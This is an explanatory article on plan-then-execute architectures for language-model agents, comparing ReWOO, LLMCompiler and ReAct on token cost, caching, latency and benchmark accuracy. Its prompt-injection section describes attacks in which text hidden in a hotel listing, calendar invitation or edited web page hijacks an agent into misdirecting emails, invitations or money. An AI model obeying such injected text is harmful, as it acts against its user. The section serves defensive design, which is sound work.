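# Plan-then-execute architectures for language-model agents

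## How tool-using agents work and what it means to fix the plan first

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, which are outside functions such as a web search, a calendar or a bank transfer. Most agents read the result of each tool call before choosing the next one. Plan-then-execute agents fix some or all of their tool calls before any result comes back. Two designs from 2023, ReWOO and LLMCompiler, did this mainly to save money and time. Security researchers have since taken up the idea because instructions hidden in a web page or an email have less influence on an agent that chose its actions before reading them.

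### Tool calls and tokens

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer supplies a description of each tool, including its name, purpose and inputs. The model uses a tool by writing a structured request, called a tool call. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result, called an observation. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the developer has described a tool named get_weather. The model replies with the tool's name and the location. The developer's program looks up the weather (15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy) and sends it back to the model in a second request. The model then writes an answer for the user.

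Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. In English, a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Providers commonly charge by the token, and the price can differ between input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes.

An agent's input tokens add up quickly because the model keeps no memory between requests. Each request must therefore repeat the instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's question, and every earlier call and observation. Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions and question take 1,000 tokens in total, and each call with its observation adds 500. The first request is 1,000 tokens long, the second 1,500, and the third 2,000. After ten requests, the agent has used 32,500 input tokens to process 5,500 tokens of distinct text. In *ReWOO*, Xu, Peng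 and colleagues (2023) mainly aimed to reduce this repetition, and they gave an exact formula for it.

Resending the conversation history is less of a burden than it was in 2023, but it still matters. The interface described in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* requires the full history by default, though a trial feature now stores the conversation so that later requests send only what is new. OpenAI can also store a conversation, but it bills all the earlier tokens as input again. Providers may charge less for text they have cached.

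### One question, answered step by step

The standard step-by-step agent comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, a name that joins "reasoning" and "acting". It runs in a loop of thought, action and observation. A thought is a passage of free text in which the model works out what it needs. It has no effect on the outside world and simply joins the text that the model will read next. An action is a tool call. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the agent picks its action at step $t$ from the context

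$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an earlier action (thoughts count as actions too). Any observation can thus influence any later call. Much of the flexibility of step-by-step agents comes from this, and so does much of their exposure to attack.

Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions for answering questions using Wikipedia. Search returns the first five sentences of a page, lookup finds the next sentence on that page containing a chosen string, and finish submits the answer.

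Suppose a user asks an agent which film director is older, Scott Derrickson or Ed Wood. The pair comes from the LLMCompiler paper, *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023), which asks whether they share a nationality. The first request contains the instructions and the question. The model writes a thought saying that it needs both birth dates and will start with Derrickson, then calls search on his name. The observation gives his date of birth, July 16, 1966. The second request contains everything so far plus that observation, and the model now searches for Wood. The third request adds the passage on Wood, who was born in 1924. The model compares the dates and answers "Ed Wood".

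Those two searches took three requests, each longer than the one before. The second search also ran only after the first had finished, although it didn't depend on the first one's results. A developer today could avoid this delay because the Claude interface lets a model make several tool calls in one reply. The agent would still choose its next step only after reading the results.

### The same question as a plan

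A plan-then-execute agent splits the work between two parts. The planner is a language model that reads the question and the tool descriptions and writes out the calls. For the two directors it might write:

```
#E1 = search("Scott Derrickson")
#E2 = search("Ed Wood")
#E3 = model("Which of these two people was born first?", #E1, #E2)
```

The names #E1, #E2 and #E3 are placeholders for results that don't exist yet. Xu and colleagues use this notation, while Kim and colleagues write $1 and $2. The executor carries out the plan by running the two searches, replacing their placeholders with the passages found, and making the third call. It can be quite simple software. Kim and colleagues note that filling in values and sending out the calls doesn't require its own language model.

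In the third line, a language model still reads the observations, and it may misread them and give the wrong answer. It cannot trigger another search, because the executor treats its reply only as a value. In ReWOO, a separate model, the Solver, reads the plan and all the results and writes the final answer.

Suppose the opening sentences about Wood had left out his birth date. The step-by-step agent would notice the gap and could call lookup with the word "born". The plan above doesn't include that lookup, so the executor would pass along a passage with no date, and the final model would have to guess or rely on what it learned in training. One remedy is replanning, in which the system shows the planner the observations so far and the planner writes a new plan.

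A planner can choose the tool calls in advance without knowing every value they will use. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to pay the bill in a file named "bill-december-2023.txt". The planner can tell from the request alone that the agent needs one call to read the file and another to send money, and it can use placeholders for the amount and the payee. Placeholders are not enough for a request to do whatever is on today's to-do list, because the planner doesn't know what steps the list will require.

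### Four degrees of commitment

Designs called "plan-then-execute" differ a good deal in how much they fix in advance. It is useful to compare them by what an observation can still change once the plan is set.

When the plan is a fixed list of calls, as in ReWOO, tool results can change only the values in the plan. The three lines above are such a list, so the same three calls run in the same order whatever the searches return.

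A fixed graph of calls also records which calls depend on which. Kim and colleagues give the example of asking how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. The plan has a search for each company and a calculation that uses both results. Neither search depends on the other, so the executor can run them at the same time and then do the calculation. The graph commits the agent to the same calls as a list would, but it fixes their order only where one call needs another's result. Any list with placeholders already implies such a graph, since the placeholders in each call show which earlier results it needs. In practice, the two designs differ in whether the executor uses the graph to run independent calls in parallel.

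The planner can instead write a fixed program with branches. For the directors, the program might have the agent look up "born" if the passage on Wood has no birth date. An observation can then determine which path the agent takes, but only among paths the planner wrote beforehand. If the program contains a loop, an observation can also determine how many times a call runs, as when the agent sends one email to each name on a list. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this design "code-then-execute" and treats it as a generalisation of the plain list.

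The loosest commitment is a plan that the agent may rewrite. Kim and colleagues allow this in LLMCompiler, and they recommend it where the possible branches are too complex to prepare in advance. The agent treats its plan as fixed until it replans, at which point an observation can lead to any call. An agent that replanned after every call would effectively be a step-by-step agent, so this category covers a range of replanning frequencies, and how often to replan is partly an empirical question.

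### Prompt injection, control flow and data flow

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content an agent reads, to make the agent act against its user. It works because a language model receives everything as text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024). In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to recommend a hotel, and one listing contains a line instructing the model always to pick that hotel. If the attack works, the user ends up with a worse hotel. The same technique can do more harm when it is used to leak private data or move money.

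In programming, control flow is which steps run and in what order, while data flow is which values pass between them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the difference with an assistant that is asked to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The plan has two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email the result to John Doe's address. If an outsider has sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description, a step-by-step agent reads them before choosing its next call, so they may lead it to do something the user never asked for, such as emailing a stranger. An agent with a fixed plan has already chosen its calls, so the invitation can't add any. The agent therefore has control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted content cannot add, remove or reorder steps.

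Fixing the plan does not protect the data that passes through it. The invitation can still alter the body of the email, so John Doe may receive a false schedule, though the email still goes to him because the user supplied his address. In one task from the AgentDojo test set, the recipient is also at risk. The user asks the agent to invite Dora to Slack, the messaging service, and says that her email address is on her website. An agent can fix both calls in advance, but it must use a placeholder for the address and fill it in from a page that an attacker might have edited. The plan guarantees that one invitation goes out, but not that it goes to Dora. CaMeL, a design from 2025, addresses this problem by labelling each value with its origin and its permitted recipients.

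A fixed plan offers no protection against the attack in the hotel listing, because the attacker only needs to change the result of a step the user requested, not add a new one. Replanning can also let an attacker change which steps the agent takes, because a planner that reads observations before writing its next plan also reads any instructions injected into them.

### Efficiency, reliability and security

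Three measures matter in judging these designs. Efficiency covers the tokens, money and time an agent uses on a task. Reliability is how often it completes the task correctly. Security is how well it resists attempts to hijack it.

AgentDojo, built by Debenedetti and colleagues, is the most common test of reliability and security together. It simulates workplaces with working tools and made-up data in four areas: office work (email, calendar and files), banking, travel booking, and messaging on Slack. The first version contains 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as sending the attacker money or emailing out a security code. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same area gives 629 attack cases: 240 in the office, 144 in banking, 140 in travel and 105 in messaging. In each case, the attacker's text is placed somewhere the agent is likely to read, such as an email or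 a web page. Ordinary code then checks the final state of the simulation, for instance whether the money was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Utility without attack is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects, and the attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The test has since grown to over 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so scores from different years may not be based on the same set. An attack success rate also means little by itself, because an agent that never did anything would score zero, the best possible result.

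## ReWOO: planning all tool calls at once to save tokens

ReWOO, short for "Reasoning WithOut Observation", is the simplest plan-then-execute design. The model lists all its tool calls at the start and doesn't revise the list as they run. This depends on the model's ability to work out which steps a task needs before seeing any results, which Xu and colleagues call foreseeable reasoning.

### Planner, Worker and Solver

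The Planner receives the question, the tool descriptions, instructions and a few worked examples ("exemplars" in the paper). For each step it writes a sentence of explanation and a tool call with a placeholder for the result. The Worker, ReWOO's executor, runs the calls. The Solver then writes the answer from the question, the explanations and the results.

One test question asks who made the 1989 comic book whose film version featured the actor Jon Polito. The Planner's list, slightly reworded and without the explanations, was:

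```
#E1 = Wikipedia["Jon Raymond Polito"]
#E2 = LLM["Which 1989 comic book fits this passage?", #E1]
#E3 = Wikipedia[#E2 + " film version"]
#E4 = LLM["Who created this comic book?", #E2, #E3]
```

Polito's Wikipedia entry mentions several films, so ReWOO uses a language model as a tool to choose among them. Given the entry, the model returns "The Rocketeer", which the Worker inserts into the next search. The Solver then gives the right answer, Dave Stevens.

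The Solver's instructions are to use the evidence with caution because long results may contain irrelevant material. Xu and colleagues found that this wording improved performance. They think it lets the Solver use its own abilities to compensate for some failures in the plan or the tools.

### How the input tokens add up

Let $C$ be the number of tokens in the instructions and tool descriptions, $S$ the number in the exemplars, and $Q$ the number in the question. An agent takes $k$ steps, and $T_j$, $A_j$ and $O_j$ are the lengths of the thought, action and observation at step $j$. A step-by-step agent then reads

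$$N_{\text{step}} = k(C + S + Q) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} (k-j)(T_j + A_j + O_j)$$

input tokens in total. The first term is the fixed opening, which the model reads at every step. The second is the growing history. The text from step 1 appears in all $k-1$ later requests, the text from step 2 in $k-2$ of them, and so on, so this term grows with the square of the number of steps.

ReWOO makes only two main requests, one to the Planner and one to the Solver. If $P_j$ is the length of the plan text for step $j$ and $E_j$ the length of its result, the total is roughly

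$$N_{\text{ReWOO}} \approx 2C + S + 2Q + \sum_{j=1}^{k} (P_j + E_j).$$

The formula assumes the two sets of instructions are equally long. It counts the exemplars once because only the Planner needs them, and each result once because only the Solver reads it.

Suppose the instructions take 400 tokens, the exemplars 1,000 and the question 100, and the task needs five steps of 200 tokens each. The step-by-step agent reads the 1,500-token opening five times (7,500 tokens) plus 2,000 tokens of history, for a total of 9,500. ReWOO reads the instructions and question twice (1,000 tokens), the exemplars once (1,000) and the five steps once (1,000), for a total of 3,000. With ten steps, the totals are 24,000 and 4,000. With one step, ReWOO reads more than the step-by-step agent, 2,200 tokens against 1,500, because it still needs both a Planner and a Solver.

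In this example, most of the waste at five steps comes from rereading the opening. Rereading the history wastes more tokens only beyond 16 steps. The formulas also leave out the text the models write and the tokens read by tools that are language models, such as the calls behind #E2 and #E4. Xu and colleagues did count the tokens used by such tools in their experiments.

### The 2023 tests

Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct, the standard step-by-step agent, on six public question sets and one of their own. Both agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old and could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time. Both had the same tools and example questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. SOTUQA, the researchers' own set, asks about the 2023 State of the Union address, which was too recent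 to be in the model's training data. The column "best without tools" gives the better result from asking the model directly or asking it to think step by step.

| Question set | Best without tools (%) | ReAct (%) | ReWOO (%) | ReAct tokens | ReWOO tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 41.6 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 80.6 | 59.4 | 66.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.4 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
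| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 64.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| PhysicsQA (school physics) | 62.2 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| SportsUnderstanding | 68.0 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 1,720 | 854 |
| SOTUQA | 60.8 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 1,840 | 1,049 |

ReWOO used fewer tokens than ReAct on every dataset. The largest saving was on HotpotQA, where the cost per thousand questions fell from $19.59 to $3.97. Much of that gap came from the prompts. HotpotQA had six exemplars, while most of the other datasets had one, and ReAct's exemplars included sample observations, some of them long Wikipedia passages. ReAct processed all of this again about five times per question. On StrategyQA, with a single exemplar and shorter runs, ReWOO saved only 24%.

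The paper's headline figure is an average 64% reduction in tokens across the six public datasets. This is correct if one compares the total tokens for all six, but HotpotQA accounts for almost half of ReAct's total. Averaging the percentage saved on each dataset gives 51%.

The accuracy claim is less sound. Xu and colleagues report an "absolute" gain of 4.4% across the same six datasets, but the averages in their table are about 58.3% for ReAct and 60.9% for ReWOO, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. The gain is about 4.5% only relative to ReAct's score. They make the same mistake for SOTUQA, where the claimed 8% absolute gain is actually 5.4 points.

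Some of these differences are also too small to mean much. The PhysicsQA set has 53 questions, so ReWOO's lead there is one question. On HotpotQA its lead is 1.6 points over 1,000 questions, which could easily be chance, and ReAct was ahead (32.2% to 30.4%) when only exact matches with the reference answer counted. The only clear improvement is 7.2 points on TriviaQA. The fair conclusion is that planning everything in advance did not reduce accuracy on these questions, which is striking given that the agent doesn't read any tool results until the end.

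However, the questions were a weak test of tool use. On TriviaQA, GSM8K and SportsUnderstanding, the model did better with no tools than with either agent design. On TriviaQA, it answered 80.6% of questions correctly without tools, using about 43 tokens per question, while ReWOO answered 66.6% correctly using 1,341. Tools clearly helped on SOTUQA, where the model could not have memorised the facts.

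Having too many tools caused some of the errors. Xu and colleagues added tools one by one on HotpotQA, and accuracy tended to fall for both designs. They examined 20 questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools but incorrectly with seven. In 17 of them, the plan misused a tool, for instance by searching for a celebrity on Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses.

### When the tools fail

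ReWOO coped better than ReAct with broken tools in a test by Xu and colleagues, even though ReAct works step by step and can see an error and try something else. The test forced every tool to return "No evidence found." on the HotpotQA questions. ReAct's accuracy fell by 40.8 points to zero, while ReWOO's fell by 29.2 points to 13.2%. ReAct also used 851 more tokens per question than it did with working tools, while ReWOO used slightly fewer.

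Xu and colleagues present this as evidence that ReWOO is relatively robust, but with the tools broken, the correct answers must have come from the model's training. The same model scored 37.8% on these questions when asked directly, far better than ReWOO did with broken tools. The test mainly shows that ReWOO always reaches a Solver, which will attempt an answer whatever the evidence. Refusals and wrong guesses also count equally against accuracy, although a user who wants sourced answers may well prefer a refusal.

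A sample run from TriviaQA shows how easily a language model can answer from memory instead of retrieved evidence. The question asks who featured on a number one single by the singer Melanie C and died in a car accident in 2002. The plan's first call searched Wikipedia for "Melanie C", but the tool found no page and returned a list of similar titles. The next call gave that list to a language model, which answered Lisa "Left Eye" Lopes. Her name was nowhere in the list, but the answer was correct, so the run is scored as a success for the plan.

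Ordinary failures help explain why ReAct did no better than ReWOO despite seeing every result. Xu and colleagues hand-labelled the causes of 100 wrong answers from each design on HotpotQA, sometimes giving a case more than one label. The reasoning went off course in 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. When one tool failed, ReAct often tried another, then alternated between the two until it ran out of tokens. It hit the 4,096-token limit in 18 cases, while ReWOO never did.

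ReWOO's mistakes came more often than ReAct's from information the Planner did not have. Searches missed the relevant information in 29 of ReWOO's failures, compared with 20 of ReAct's. One typical plan relied on a search for a person to return their age, but it did not. The Solver also missed the answer in 11 cases where the plan and the evidence were both sound, compared with 3 for ReAct.

The token limit affects how far these results apply to current models. ReAct got about 592 of the 1,000 HotpotQA questions wrong. If 18% of those runs, or roughly 107, hit the limit, answering 16 of them correctly would have closed the gap with ReWOO. Some of those runs were stuck in loops that a higher limit would not have fixed. Still, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a limit of a million tokens for most recent Claude models, so those models no longer have this handicap.

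### Tasks a planner cannot foresee

In all seven question sets, the steps needed are more or less clear from the question itself, which helps with planning. Xu and colleagues give a counterexample from AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent is in a room with 27 objects and pieces of furniture, including 12 shelves, 5 drawers, 4 cabinets and a safe. It has to put a vase in the safe but isn't told where the vase is.

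A step-by-step agent looks in one place after another and stops when it finds a vase. A Planner that writes every call in advance must include a visit to every place the vase could be. If there is one vase and it is equally likely to be in any of the 26 places other than the safe, the step-by-step agent finds it after 13.5 visits on average, while the full plan has 26. Xu and colleagues note that the plan is always as long as the step-by-step agent's worst case. A program with a loop that stopped at the first vase would avoid most of the extra visits, but ReWOO's plans are plain lists and cannot include loops.

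The same difficulty arises wherever an agent has to explore, for example when it looks for a bug in unfamiliar code or clicks through a website it has never seen. Each result determines which steps make sense next, so the number of possible plans quickly becomes too large to write out.

### Does the saving survive prompt caching?

ReWOO's cost argument assumes that providers charge full price every time a model rereads the same text. This stopped being true in 2024, when OpenAI introduced prompt caching with a 50% discount on input tokens its models had recently processed. With caching, the provider keeps the intermediate values a model computes for each token and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. Caching suits step-by-step agents well because each request repeats the previous one with a little more added at the end.

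Suppose reread tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. In the five-step example, the step-by-step agent reads 2,300 tokens for the first time, at full price (the 1,500-token opening and four steps of 200 tokens each). The other 7,200 tokens are repeats and cost as much as 720 new ones. The total is equivalent to 3,020 new tokens, about the same as ReWOO's 3,000.

Discounts for cached tokens have since become larger on the newest models. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens on most recent models and a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* also lists a twentieth for the Gemini 4 models. Anthropic charges a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. But OpenAI and Anthropic now charge at least 1.25 times the normal price to store text in the cache.

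The table below applies these prices to the worked example, including the 1.25 charge for each token the step-by-step agent reads for the first time. All figures are expressed as the equivalent number of full-price input tokens.

| Design and price of cached tokens | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no caching | 9,500 | 68,000 |
| Step by step, one tenth | 3,595 | 12,895 |
| Step by step, one twentieth | 3,235 | 9,760 |
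| Step by step, one fortieth | 3,055 | 8,193 |
| ReWOO, no caching | 3,000 | 6,000 |

Caching removes nearly all of ReWOO's advantage in input costs on short tasks. On long tasks a smaller advantage remains, between about a quarter and a half at 20 steps, because the cost of rereading still grows with the square of the number of steps, even at the discounted rate. However, long tasks are also the ones for which a complete plan is hardest to write.

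ReWOO can also use caching, since the Planner's instructions and examples are the same for every question, but this changes the comparison little. If the shared opening is already cached for both designs, cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the usual price, and storage is free, the five-step totals are 1,760 for the step-by-step agent and 1,740 for ReWOO.

Measured savings from caching are also large. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran step-by-step agents that searched the web to answer research questions, with 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions. With the best caching method for each model, costs fell by 80% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two highest figures are close to the 80% that ReWOO saved on HotpotQA, though the tasks were very different. Most of the benefit came from caching the fixed instructions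 alone, and repeated instructions also dominate the five-step example.

Developers can lose the caching discount without noticing. Lumer and colleagues warn that a timestamp or user name near the start of the instructions makes each request look new, and that a change in the list of tools can do the same. The cache also expires, after five minutes with Anthropic's cheapest option and after at least 30 with OpenAI's default. If an agent waits an hour for a person to approve a step, the developer may pay again for its whole history. OpenAI's recent models also don't cache prompts shorter than 1,024 tokens. In these cases, ReWOO's original argument still holds.

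### Output tokens and newer tests

Caching makes input cheaper but doesn't change the price of output, which now accounts for much of the bill. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 for cached ones and $40 for output, so one output token costs as much as 100 cached ones. Many current models also write long internal reasoning before they act, and users pay for it as output. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning before each of five calls would cost as much as 12,500 uncached input tokens, about four times the total input cost of either design in the example.

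A planner that reasons once for the whole task could save much of that, as long as it does not need five times as much reasoning. *As Expected?* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes down what it expects to observe and the system checks this against what happens. On 134 AlfWorld tasks, the method's token cost was 70% of ReAct's with Qwen3.5-4B and 59% with the larger Qwen3.5-9B. Those figures weight each token by its price and assume no caching, but most of the saving came from reduced internal reasoning, which caching would not have made cheaper. This is only indirect evidence about ReWOO, because the method looks at observations along the way.

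Planning all the tool calls at once also makes it easier to use a smaller, cheaper model. Because the Planner never reads tool results, its training data needs only questions and plans. Xu and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 model write 4,000 plans, kept the roughly 2,000 that led to correct answers, and used them to train a model with 7 billion parameters, about a twenty-fifth of the size they give for GPT-3.5. As the Planner, it roughly matched GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and StrategyQA. This advantage remains even with caching, although developers can also run a step-by-step agent on a small model.

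*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent equivalent to the 2023 comparison. It tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, on about 3,000 questions that required searching Wikipedia or structured databases. The two designs had nearly identical instructions, except that one had to write the entire plan and the other a single action at a time. Accuracy was about equal, and full planning used two to three times fewer tokens, well below the fivefold saving in the original HotpotQA test. Caching would probably make the saving in money smaller still. Unlike ReWOO, the planner could write a new plan when a call failed. Otani and colleagues suspect that full planning got its reputation for brittleness partly because earlier studies gave it no way to recover from errors. They also note that current models can answer many HotpotQA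 questions without tools, so the weakness of the 2023 tests has grown.

Results were less favourable to planning in *MobilityBench* (2026), a test of agents that plan real-world travel routes. ReAct used about 35% more input tokens than a plan-and-execute agent, but it generally completed more tasks correctly. Caching could erase a difference that small, and the plan-and-execute agent would then be somewhat less accurate for little or no saving.

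## LLMCompiler: running planned tool calls in parallel

LLMCompiler adds parallel execution to the kind of plan that ReWOO writes. Kim and colleagues borrowed the idea from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler can speed up a program by finding instructions that don't depend on each other and letting the processor run them at the same time.

### From a plan to parallel calls

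LLMCompiler's Planner has instructions to number each call, to refer to earlier results with placeholders, and to make the plan as parallel as possible. For the question about Microsoft's and Apple's market values, it might write:

```
$1 = search("Microsoft market value")
$2 = search("Apple market value")
$3 = math("How much must $1 rise to exceed $2?")
$4 = finish()
```

As the placeholders show, the math call has to wait for both searches.

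The Task Fetching Unit, which is ordinary software, sends each call to the Executor as soon as its inputs are ready. When a result comes back, the unit inserts it into the calls that need it. The Executor runs the calls it receives in parallel. Its tools can be simple functions or language models. The math tool, for instance, is a language model that turns a question into a formula for a calculator.

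Every plan ends with finish. A language model then reads the results and writes the answer, or the Planner replans.

The Executor can also start before the plan is complete, because the Planner streams the plan line by line. Streaming made little difference when the tools were fast. On ParallelQA, a test with a slower math tool, it cut the average time from 21.7 to 16.7 seconds.

### The timing of one question

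Suppose a model call takes 1.5 seconds, a search 2 seconds and the arithmetic 1 second. A step-by-step agent calls the model before each of the three tool calls and once more for the answer. The four model calls take 6 seconds and the tools take 5, for a total of 11 seconds. LLMCompiler takes 6 seconds in total: 1.5 for the plan, 2 for both searches together, 1 for the arithmetic and 1.5 for the answer. Making two fewer model calls saves 3 seconds, and running the searches in parallel saves 2.

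With streaming, the total could be slightly lower. If the Planner takes half a second to write each of the first three lines, the searches start after 0.5 and 1 second, the arithmetic starts after 3 seconds, and the answer is ready after 5.5 seconds.

This example assumes that the model can write a whole plan as quickly as it can choose one call. Kim and colleagues drop that assumption in their own model of the timing. Let $p_i$ be the time the model needs to write call $i$, and $e_i$ the time the tool needs to run it. For $N$ independent calls, leaving out the final answer and streaming,

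$$T_{\text{step}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i + e_i), \qquad T_{\text{plan}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i + \max_i e_i.$$

If the tools are slow and take equally long, the planned version is close to $N$ times faster. If the model takes most of the time, the two versions take about equally long, because Kim and colleagues assume that the model spends a similar amount of time writing in both.

### Speed and cost in 2023

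Kim and colleagues ran their experiments in autumn 2023 and published them at a conference in 2024. They compared LLMCompiler with ReAct and with a feature OpenAI had just introduced that let its models request several calls at once. They used three question sets:

- HotpotQA, here limited to about 1,500 questions that compare two things and so need two searches.
- Movie Recommendation, 500 questions that ask which of four films is most like another four, so there are eight films to look up.
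- ParallelQA, the researchers' own set of 113 questions, which need searches followed by arithmetic. One asks about population density if Texas merged with Florida and California with Michigan.

The table shows the results with OpenAI's models, gpt-3.5-turbo for the first two sets and gpt-4-turbo for ParallelQA. For the first two sets, ReAct's accuracy and times come from a version with extra instructions not to repeat searches or stop early.

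| Question set | Design | Correct (%) | Seconds per question | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | ReAct | 62.47 | 7.12 | $5.00 |
| HotpotQA | OpenAI parallel calls | 62.05 | 4.42 | $2.66 |
| HotpotQA | LLMCompiler | 62.00 | 3.95 | $1.47 |
| Movie Recommendation | ReAct | 72.47 | 20.47 | $20.46 |
| Movie Recommendation | OpenAI parallel calls | 77.00 | 7.42 | $6.14 |
| Movie Recommendation | LLMCompiler | 77.13 | 5.47 | $3.04 |
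| ParallelQA | ReAct | 89.09 | 35.90 | $480 |
| ParallelQA | OpenAI parallel calls | 87.32 | 19.29 | $260 |
| ParallelQA | LLMCompiler | 89.38 | 16.69 | $103 |

Kim and colleagues report that LLMCompiler was 1.80 times faster and 3.37 times cheaper than ReAct on HotpotQA, 3.74 times faster and 6.73 times cheaper on Movie Recommendation, and 2.15 times faster and 4.65 times cheaper on ParallelQA. These costs predate discounts for cached text, which would have reduced ReAct's costs the most. Like ReWOO, LLMCompiler also used shorter worked examples than ReAct.

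Running searches in parallel accounted for less than 4 of the 15 seconds that LLMCompiler saved over ReAct on Movie Recommendation. An average search took 0.61 seconds, so eight in a row would have taken about 4.9 seconds. LLMCompiler had to wait only for the slowest of the eight, which took 1.13 seconds on average. Nearly all the rest of the savings must have come from calling the model less often and using fewer input and output tokens. ReAct used about 20,000 input tokens per question, compared with 2,800 for LLMCompiler. LLMCompiler would therefore have been much faster even with instant tools, contrary to the assumption about equal writing times.

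The remaining model calls are also why eight parallel searches didn't make the system eight times faster. Writing the plan took 1.88 seconds and writing the answer took 1.62, together well over half of the total time.

### The accuracy gain depends on the baseline

Kim and colleagues claim accuracy gains of up to about 9% over ReAct, but the table shows little of this. On HotpotQA, ReAct with the extra instructions beat LLMCompiler by about seven questions in 1,500. On ParallelQA, LLMCompiler led by one correct answer across three runs of 113 questions.

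With OpenAI's models, the extra instructions clearly improved ReAct's score only on Movie Recommendation, raising it from 68.60% to 72.47%. This closed almost half the gap to LLMCompiler's 77.13%.

ReAct's main problem on this test was stopping early. On about 85% of the questions, the original version answered before it had looked up all eight films, and the fewer it looked up, the less accurate it was. LLMCompiler completed all eight searches 99% of the time. OpenAI's parallel calls scored almost the same as LLMCompiler, so the benefit seems to come from requesting all the searches before reading any results, which doesn't require a separate planner.

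ReAct's other failure was repeating calls, most visibly on HotpotQA with LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from Meta. When a search returned too little, ReAct often ran it again, and it made more than four calls on about 10% of questions. It answered fewer than 10% of those questions correctly, while LLMCompiler, which stopped after two searches, got about half of them right. In under 3% of cases, ReAct did better than LLMCompiler because it reacted to the results by making a third search under a different name.

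These failures may be due more to the models of 2023 than to the step-by-step approach in general, since Otani and colleagues found no such accuracy gap with newer models.

The ParallelQA result for LLaMA-2 is unusable as printed because its figures are inconsistent. The results table gives ReAct an accuracy of 59.59% and a time of 15.47 seconds, and LLMCompiler 68.14% and 26.20 seconds. By those times LLMCompiler is slower, but the same row lists it as 2.27 times faster. That speedup is correct only if ReAct took 59.59 seconds, but the reported accuracy gain of about 9% is correct only if 59.59 is ReAct's accuracy.

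ParallelQA is also a favourable test for a planner. Kim and colleagues chose questions that the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article could answer, so that failed searches would not affect the scores. But a fixed plan is weakest when a search fails. The Planner caused 3 of LLMCompiler's 36 wrong answers. Most of the others came from the tools, for example when the math tool chose the wrong figure or mishandled units.

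### Replanning in the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 2, 4, 4 and 7, one solution is 4 × (7 − 4) × 2. Kim and colleagues started from Tree of Thoughts, an existing method in which a language model proposes first steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, which leaves 2, 3 and 4. Another model call rates whether each set of remaining numbers could still lead to 24, and the method keeps the most promising sets for the next round.

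In this method, the second round's calls depend on which proposals survive the first, so the Planner cannot cover the whole game with one fixed graph. LLMCompiler instead plans one round, runs its proposals and ratings in parallel, and replans if none has reached 24. On 100 games with GPT-4, it took 83.6 seconds per game and solved 75%, compared with 241.2 seconds and 74% for the original method.

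This is stronger evidence for parallel execution than for flexible replanning. Each new plan repeats the same steps of proposing, rating and selecting, so a programmer could write that loop once and run the calls within each round in parallel.

Another type of HotpotQA question required replanning but offered little to run in parallel. To find what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, for example, LLMCompiler first searches for the actress, then replans and searches for her career. It scored 26.3% on such questions in 4.70 seconds, compared with 23.1% in 6.42 seconds for ReAct with the extra instructions. Kim and colleagues attribute ReAct's lower score and longer time to repeated calls, which still spoiled 5% of its runs. ReWOO's plan for the comic-book question showed that such questions can also be handled without replanning.

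### WebShop: better planning or wider search?

WebShop simulates an online store. The agent receives a request, such as one for a black, queen-sized bed under $140, and has to buy the item that fits it best. Kim and colleagues gave LLMCompiler two tools. The search tool typically returns ten items, and the explore tool opens the pages of all the items found and collects their prices, options and features.

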